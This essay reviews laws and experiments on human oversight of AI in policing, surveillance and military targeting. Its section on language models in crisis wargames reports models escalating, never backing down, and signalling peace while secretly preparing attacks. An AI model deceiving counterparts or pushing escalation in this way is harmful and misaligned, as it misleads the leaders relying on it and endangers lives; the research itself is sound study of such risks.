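The EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices*, police may use it where strictly necessary to look for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these exceptions as options that each member state may choose to adopt.

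Even when the EU AI Act allows police to use real-time biometric identification in public, they may use it only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. Under *Article 5*, they must first get binding authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start the cameras and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. *Recital 35*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "express and specific" authorisation, so a judge can't approve a whole summer of deployments in advance.

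Mondaq notes that the ban covers police use of the systems but not their sale. It also covers only live searches. Police who search recordings for a face will fall under a looser rule, which doesn't apply yet. It requires authorisation within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the crime.

Article 5 also prohibits software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Human involvement can make an otherwise banned use lawful, because police may use such software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The facts must come before the score, so an officer who starts with a high score and then looks for facts to justify it does not meet this condition. A file written afterwards may not show which came first.

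Enforcement is hard to judge. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that responsibility was scattered among many national authorities and that none had announced any action.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

For permitted but "high-risk" uses, including much police and border software, the Act relies on human oversight. Most of the duty falls on the company that builds the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the builder must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

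These duties cover two of the four conditions that the EDPS adopted for effective oversight fairly well, namely the means to intervene and access to information. They cover a third, the authority to overrule, at least on paper. They set no limit on workload, so an overseer who is well trained and understands the system perfectly may still have only eight seconds to review each alert.

Under an extra safeguard for remote facial recognition, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on whether they work independently. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts one false match in five. If their errors are unrelated, the pair will accept one in 25, but if the second person follows the first, the pair will still accept one in five. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the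 two to be the system's operator and suggests that automatically logged confirmations can be enough. But a log of two confirmations doesn't show whether the second person could see the first one's answer.

The Act also allows states to drop the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A stadium might therefore need two people to confirm a match before turning away a banned fan, while police might need only one before arresting him. The usual defence is that officers on the street have little time, which is true when they face a man carrying a knife but hardly when they find someone wanted for an unpaid fine.

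None of these oversight duties is in effect yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the delayed uses. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some systems on the market before the deadline also qualify for a grace period, which gives police forces a reason to buy early.

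### Where the AI Act stops

The Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. It therefore doesn't cover targeting software like Maven or a system that only an intelligence service uses. If the police use the same system to look for burglars, the exclusion no longer holds, because the system isn't used exclusively for national security.

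*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis for the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court, and that national security is hard to separate in practice from ordinary public security. *La Quadrature du Net* illustrates both points. France argued that its intelligence programme was outside EU law, but the judges disagreed because the programme imposed duties on private telecoms companies. An intelligence service that searches its own files with its own software may now fall outside both EU privacy law and the AI Act. But if it makes a phone company do the analysis, a person must still re-examine each flag before anyone acts on it, even if the AI Act does not apply.

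### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may take most significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without a new Act.

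As an exception, the police needn't tell a suspect about an automated decision if doing so would, for example, obstruct an investigation, provided a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is practicable. This review replaces the suspect's chance to object, and the reviewer doesn't hear from the suspect.

These rules hardly affect live facial recognition, because an officer decides whether to approach someone. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* describes the law that does govern it as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, because the force's policies gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras.

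London's Metropolitan Police rewrote its live facial recognition policy in September 2024. The new version was challenged by Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom the cameras near London Bridge had mistaken for his brother. Judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed their claim in April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They explain that they had to decide only whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They didn't consider whether the cameras were disproportionate, because the claimants hadn't argued that. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

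London's rules are detailed, but much more permissive than the EU's.

| | EU AI Act | Metropolitan Police policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | A court or independent authority, for each use | An authorising officer in the force, for each deployment |
| Whom police may look for | A specific victim, missing person or suspect in a listed crime | Also people wanted by the courts and people under certain court orders |
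| Where | Wherever the authorisation allows | Crime or missing-person hotspots, protected events and sites, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be |
| Who confirms a match | Two people from December 2027, unless the law exempts the police | Specially trained officers, with no minimum of two |
| Who can stop it | The authority, by refusing | The commander on the ground, at any time |

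A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or how fast it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police district. Half the district would qualify if no area were in the top quarter on both measures. Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The claimants offered a mathematician's evidence on how much of London this would cover, but the judges refused to admit it because the breadth of a power doesn't make it arbitrary. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the court was not ruling on the merits of facial recognition.

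The policy says that an alert must not automatically lead to an approach and does not by itself justify an arrest, search or detention. But it also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person once they have compared the pictures. Between January and early October 2025, the system produced 12 false alerts. The police didn't engage with the person in four of those cases, but they did in the other eight, despite the officer's check.

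Thompson's experience, under the older policy, shows why such an encounter matters even without an arrest. The officers doubted he was the man on the list, but they still questioned him, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A reviewer who is only slightly unsure can leave the person flagged to correct the machine's mistake.

In November 2026 the government promised a law on police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), forces will have to test their systems independently for bias and follow a statutory code. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police will be allowed to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. Unless Parliament tightens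 this condition, it will do little to limit police use, because in a place like central London a wanted person could be present almost anywhere.

EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the planned Police Reform Bill would make the changes in England and Wales. William Webster, the commissioner who currently oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, supports a new law but wants clearer safeguards. In his consultation response, reported by The Stack, he warned against reducing policing to "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs". In its announcement, the government stresses officers' role but sets no minimum time or number of people for checking a match, though a statutory code could.

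### Searching for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but doesn't approve individual targets. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and analysts can search it for a particular American, usually without a warrant.

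Congress tightened the rules for the FBI in 2024. Before searching for information about an American, an agent normally needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, and must write down the facts that make the search likely to find information the law allows the FBI to look for. The bureau's deputy director must approve any search for an elected official. Agents must have been trained within the past year, and Justice Department lawyers audit the searches afterwards. These duties are more specific than those in most privacy laws, but everyone who approves a search beforehand works for the FBI.

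Campaigners want an independent judge to approve FBI access to Americans' information. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, treats a warrant based on probable cause as the minimum for that access. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the law has long allowed the government to evade privacy protections. A warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie. A federal trial judge in Brooklyn later held that FBI searches for this information ordinarily require a warrant, though that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

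The government replies, much as Posner did, that agents often have to search before they have probable cause. It adds that some searches concern victims, such as a company that foreign hackers have attacked. Having to show probable cause first would be a real burden, but every warrant requirement puts the same burden on the police. An exception for people who consent would easily cover the searches that concern victims.

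Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it for short periods while the two sides argued over warrants, but another temporary extension failed after members of both parties opposed it, as the Associated Press's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. The authority lapsed on 12 June. Collection continued because the court had approved the programme for another year in March, and companies must keep complying until that approval runs out, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would do so. The expiry date was meant to give Congress power over the programme, but the lapse has so far had little effect on the agencies.

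AI may weaken these search rules, because they apply only when somebody searches with a term, such as a name or an email address, that is likely to identify an American. Suppose an analyst asks a language model who in the collected messages seems to be helping a foreign group, and the model names a woman in Ohio. Nobody typed her name, so it is unclear whether anyone needed approval. A warrant requirement that depended on the search term would have the same problem. Congress could avoid it by requiring approval before an analyst reads or receives an American's messages, however the software found them.

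### Data the government buys, and local limits

Data that an agency buys from a broker comes with no such approval rule. An FBI agent needs a supervisor's permission to search the Section 702 collection for an American's emails, but an agent looking up the same person's movements in a purchased database mostly has to follow the bureau's own policies. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for much of this data, but the Senate never voted on it. Intelligence agencies have since adopted common principles for sensitive purchased data, which they apply themselves, and they check their own compliance.

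Congress also hasn't passed a general law on police use of facial recognition, so states and cities have passed their own. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when decisions based on facial recognition have legal effects, and defines it as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Maryland limits the technology to listed crimes and prohibits arrests based on a match alone. Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, counts more than 20 jurisdictions, including Boston and San Francisco, that bar police from using it.

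Elsewhere the usual safeguard is a written warning that a match is only a lead. Wessler argues from cases such as Detroit's that these warnings don't work. One problem is that officers often follow up a match by putting the photograph in a lineup and asking a witness to choose, which may not be an independent check. The software picked that face because it resembles the culprit, so an honest witness is likely to pick it too. A law that requires only "further investigation" allows this. A better law would require evidence that doesn't depend on what the person looks like, such as a phone record or a fingerprint.

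### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some emphasize officials' power to overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that nearly all the research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies requires.

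In his view, such rules can do harm as well as fail to help. By promising that a person will have the final say, an agency can justify buying a program that would otherwise be too inaccurate to defend. If the program then harms someone, the official who failed to catch the error takes the blame instead of the vendor and the managers who chose the program. The AI Act's exemption for police profiling shows how this could happen, since having a human assessment is part of what makes the software legal.

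Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, then publish its case and win approval through a democratic process. An agency that couldn't show that its reviewers catch errors couldn't use the tool, or at least couldn't cite the reviewers as a safeguard.

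One answer is that even a properly approved system makes mistakes about particular people. Officers let Thompson go after he showed them a passport photograph on his phone and they checked his brother's police record. A public hearing a year earlier could not have secured his release. Approval can also legitimise a bad tool, as a reviewer can, and it works poorly for secret programmes. Congress has publicly debated and renewed Section 702 several times without persuading its critics that the safeguards are adequate.

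But Green wants proof that reviewers help, rather than their abolition, and defenders of oversight can accept that if the proof is practical to obtain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector can confirm that a facial recognition system has a stop button and that its operators attended a course. Experimenters could mix known false matches into the real alerts, at the usual pace of work, and count how many the operators reject. Article 14 doesn't specify which kind of test a police force would have to pass.

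## Experiments on people who supervise AI, and on AI given command

Green wants agencies to prove that their reviewers catch errors. To test whether people can catch errors, researchers have deliberately given them bad advice and counted how often they followed it.

Several of these experiments have the same basic design. A person makes a judgement, receives a recommendation, and may then change the first answer.

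### How often people follow bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play the operator of an armed drone. To make the task feel serious, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. Each participant then saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking the presence of enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

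This happened 12 times. The robot's program made it disagree with the participant in half the rounds, whoever was right, and it never analysed the pictures.

The first experiment used 135 university students. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy was 53.8%, little better than chance. In the second experiment, 423 American adults took part online. They reversed 67.3% of identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants also reversed their decisions about the missile in 61.9% of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

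Accuracy fell by those amounts only in rounds when the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people nearly always kept their answer, so over all 12 rounds the students' accuracy fell by roughly nine percentage points.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of identifications with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text. An agency therefore can't expect a plain interface to prevent this problem.

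The participants had some reason to defer to the robots. Those online rated the robots as more capable than themselves. Participants weren't told whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds, and they couldn't look at the symbol again. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and believes that a partner is right 90% of the time, should switch whenever the two disagree. There were six disagreements in 12 rounds, when a student with a partner that good should have expected about four. This was the main clue that something was wrong, and few people would notice it.

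Much of this isn't automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the participants had no accessible evidence against the robot. The experiment measures how people behave when a machine has an undeserved reputation and they can't check its work. An officer who approves targets from software with an unknown error rate may be in much the same position.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military identification, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police. They also didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so their results can't show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. It is mildly reassuring that participants changed their minds less readily after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies, which means they were harder to persuade to strike than to hold back.

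### A little knowledge of AI

A fairer test of supervision gives people something they can check. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

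Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using questions about familiarity, experience and factual knowledge. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it and trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails. Psychologists call the overconfidence of beginners the Dunning-Kruger effect.

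The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Someone who rarely switches may be well informed or just stubborn. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly.

If the curve is right, a short course on AI could lead a wary reviewer to trust it too much. That would matter for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which rely on trained overseers. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge and didn't train anyone, so their study can't show that a course would have this effect.

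Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, a more troubling result for anyone who hopes labels will help. A system's testing record is the best reason to trust or distrust it, but the public hardly took it into account.

### Cadets against civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer, the researchers counted how often people switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended.

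| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of percentages describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The lower pair divides the mistakes by all the easy rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The higher pair comes from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It uses only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, which roughly doubles the rates. The higher pair is the better measure of how often a supervisor will accept a bad recommendation.

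Even the higher pair of figures probably understates the problem, because a participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch answers and so counts as not having followed it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If each group was as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, the AI's wrong advice contradicted the cadets about 77% of the time and the civilians about 52%. On that assumption, the cadets followed about 11% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and the civilians about 35%.

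Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The figure can't support that conclusion, because it counts everyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice. It must therefore include people who had the right answer from the start and whom the AI agreed with. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The true rate of aversion could be far lower. It is worth measuring properly, because ignoring a correct machine can also kill people, as it did when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

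The cadets' advantage looks real, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain it, though they say they can't prove this. Consistent with that explanation, the cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

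But people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets took the test in May 2025 and the civilians in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That's true, but deciding how far to trust an AI does require it. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 52% on a choice between two answers is close to guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The regression controls for practice scores and still finds a gap, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

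The cadets' rate is also based on only 20 mistakes, so the true figure could plausibly be between 4% and 12%. The experiment covers only errors of commission, because participants could not correct themselves when they received no advice. It therefore provides no evidence about threats an operator misses because the software doesn't flag them.

### Comparing two faces

Police officers who check a facial recognition alert have a harder task than counting the features of an aircraft, because no list of features settles whether two photographs show the same stranger.

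In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested people on this kind of work, using the lists of similar faces that software produces when it screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, probably because they seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. A police force could therefore improve its checks by choosing and training the right people, but it can't assume that experience alone will make officers good at the task.

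An officer on the street sees a single pair of pictures, which is easier to judge than a list of candidates. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard and colleagues showed volunteers single pairs and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged whether the two faces matched. These volunteers shifted their own similarity ratings towards the earlier verdict, equally whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. They were no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the verdict changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match.

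This is a problem for live facial recognition, because an officer sees a pair of faces only after the software has scored it as a likely match. Mixing known false matches into the alerts would test the officers and could also reduce this effect, because an alert would no longer imply a match. The experiment also supports having the second reviewer, where the law requires one, work without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

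Better software doesn't necessarily make the officer's task easier, because the false alerts that remain are more likely to show people who really do look alike.

### Experts doing their own jobs

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias because their participants have little reason to care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 evaluations of AI assistance and tried to explain why their results differ. They report that nine found automation bias and four didn't, although the groups they describe include ten that found it.

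Five of the studies that found bias hired online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited experts but gave them tasks outside their jobs. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

The drone experiments partly fit this pattern, because paid online participants deferred to the robot more often than students in a laboratory did. But expertise, motivation and familiarity with the task varied together in the reviewed studies, so it isn't clear which one helps. Ziadeh and Knoche also count studies without pooling their measurements, and a study of a few clinicians can fail to find bias because it is too small to detect it.

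How far the result applies to soldiers and police depends on their working conditions. An overworked intelligence analyst has expert knowledge but faces the same pressure as an online worker to accept the AI's answer and move on.

According to the review, people rely on a recommendation more when they see it before forming their own view, and they use AI more appropriately when they already have a view to test. In the drone and aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before receiving advice. Targeting software usually doesn't require this. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the screen when the user starts looking. For this reason, the experiments may understate automation bias in practice.

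### Advice about values

All the tasks so far had a correct answer, but there is none for how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested how steady judgements of this kind are when a machine offers moral advice.

For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant in a simulated command centre as part of a course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The options ranged from letting all the soldiers die and saving all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and letting all the civilians die, with about four million. The other three options were compromises between these.

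Each cadet chose three times. After the first choice, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. After the second, it recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead. Neither recommendation contained new facts.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant changed their decisions, just under half of each group. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their decisions again after the second recommendation. By the end, about a third of all the cadets protected civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less. Several wrote that they distrusted a computer's morals, but cadets with a robot were about as likely to change their decisions as those with a human assistant.

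With groups this small, there could be a real difference of 25 percentage points between robot and human even though the percentages matched. Tossell and colleagues also had no group of cadets who answered three times without advice, and they gave everyone the two recommendations in the same order. Some cadets may therefore have changed their answers because they had second thoughts or wanted to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. The dilemma is also very different from real targeting, since the law forbids killing civilians merely to lower the total number of deaths.

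Still, a short recommendation changed half the answers of trained people, most of whom presumably had convictions about the question. If targeting software can sway its user by mentioning one consideration and leaving out another, it partly determines the user's value judgement. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present competing values together. A targeting display could easily do this by always showing the expected civilian deaths beside the expected military gain.

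### When a human check makes the result more accurate

A reviewer who trusts the AI too little can also make the result worse. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out when a human decision improves accuracy, and tested their answer in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned more for correct answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, couldn't search. It gave each statement a probability of being true, which the researchers had calibrated so that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

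Call the AI's probability *x*. Anyone who simply follows the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V(x)* be how often people are right when they see that probability and decide for themselves. A human decision then improves accuracy only where

*V(x)* > max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

When the AI rated a statement at 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When the AI's figure was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it. The most accurate arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and leave the rest to people.

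The researchers estimated *V* with 1,501 participants, then tried several arrangements on 2,000 others. They later estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that could search the web.

| Who decides | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.6 Sol (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| A person who sees the AI's probability | 72.3% correct | 83.0% correct |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI when it is confident, a person otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

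Participants were right 68.9% of the time without AI help, and more often with it. But when they had the final say in every case, they did slightly worse than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

The opposite happened in the drone experiments, where people gave up correct answers for worthless advice. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers could look for their own evidence, while the drone operators had only a fading memory of a symbol. If so, it is wrong to generalise that people trust machines too much or too little, and an agency has to test its own reviewers on its own task.

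The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it put at 50%. The reduced effort did only modest harm in this experiment, but it would matter more in a police force that requires an officer to confirm every match. The officer is likely to look least carefully at the matches with the highest scores, so any false match among those will be the hardest to catch.

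With the stronger model, consulting people is worthwhile on only about 14% of statements and raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Giving them the final say on everything would lower it by more than three points. These figures assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produces it. They may also make people look slightly better than they are, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors by the newer model that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

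Fact-checking differs from policing and war in ways that limit how far these results apply to them. Agarwal and colleagues counted both kinds of error equally, but most people think bombing a family is worse than letting a truck escape. The researchers note that their method can accommodate other goals, but someone would first have to decide how much worse one error is than the other. The method also needs many past cases with known answers, and an army seldom learns for certain who was in a building it destroyed. If an enemy starts hiding launchers in delivery vans, the change can make last month's calibration unusable.

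If approval exists to ensure that someone is accountable for a death, a loss of three percentage points might be worth accepting, though in a bombing campaign that loss could mean more people die.

### Language models in command of a crisis

Researchers have also run games in which language models play the leaders of rival states without human supervision. Nobody is known to be planning to give models real leadership of a state, but military staffs already use the same kind of model to rank targets and could use it to suggest responses to an attack. The games give some idea of what responses the models might suggest.

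*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and American national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the researchers framed the scenario.

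Payne, of King's College London, wanted longer contests in which reputations could form. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely modelled on the Cold War. The 21 games totalled 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 or so possible actions ran from surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

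No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any game, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Payne found that the nuclear taboo didn't hold the models back, and that full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models also signalled peaceful intentions while they prepared to attack.

Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour sharply. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no time limit and lost all three that had one. One model that had seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. These contrasts come from a handful of games, and only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else about those scenarios may have caused the change.

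Payne's results may not apply to a real war. Nobody dies in a game, and a model trained on histories, novels and strategy manuals may treat the crisis as a contest it is supposed to win. Payne's games all ended with a winner, 86% of them by a knockout, and refusing to back down may be competent play under such rules. He had no human players, so his results don't show that people in the same game would have been more cautious. Payne himself argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all three that he tested, and they may behave differently.

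These points are good reasons not to treat the games as a forecast of how often an AI would start a nuclear war, but they are less convincing as reasons to ignore the results. A staff officer who asks a language model for options will also describe the crisis in text, often with a deadline, and the model will have no better way to distinguish a real crisis from a game. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were also playing a game, and they were less aggressive than the models.

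When a leader keeps the final decision, the danger is that the model never recommends backing down and the leader is as easily swayed as Tossell's cadets. Researchers cannot measure this danger with games played only between models. They would have to put people in charge of the simulated state, give some of them a language model as an adviser and others a human staff, and compare how far each group escalates.

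## What the public and soldiers say they want

In American polls from 2026, more than seven in ten adults wanted a person to make the final decision to kill. They were much more divided over software that picks targets for that person to approve, and over surveillance, where answers varied greatly with the wording of the question.

### Which systems officers trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a war against an equally strong enemy. Each description randomly combined features such as the technology's precision, how much a person controlled it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Comparing the answers let Lushenko estimate how much each feature changed the officers'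 trust.

On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers gave systems that shared control with a person an average of 0.68 and fully autonomous systems 0.59. They also trusted manually operated systems less than shared-control ones, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. But one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", and full autonomy reduced trust more when the mission was a strike.

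Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust more than the level of human control did. Trust fell by 0.31 between the lowest and highest death tolls, and by 0.09 between shared control and full autonomy. The gap depends partly on the ranges Lushenko chose, since the highest toll was far beyond what most single strikes cause. Still, it suggests that these officers judge a system more by its results, as Arkin does, than by who makes the decision, as Heyns does.

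Regulation raised trust about as much as shared control did. Systems under international regulation scored 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, a negligible difference, although Lushenko emphasises international rules. Telling the officers that China or Russia also used the technology had no clear effect.

The sample was small. Lushenko writes in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that it included nearly 100 officers and doesn't represent the US military as a whole. That article treats the survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield, while the later paper applies it to national leaders' decisions. The battlefield reading fits better because the officers read about a technology used by Army forces, not software advising a president.

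In November 2023, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities, also took part in the experiment. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially when those contributed most to the mission. But in a study by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets were less convinced than civilians that AI is more accurate than people, and they followed bad AI advice less often. Young soldiers may therefore trust AI more than their commanders do but less than other people their age.

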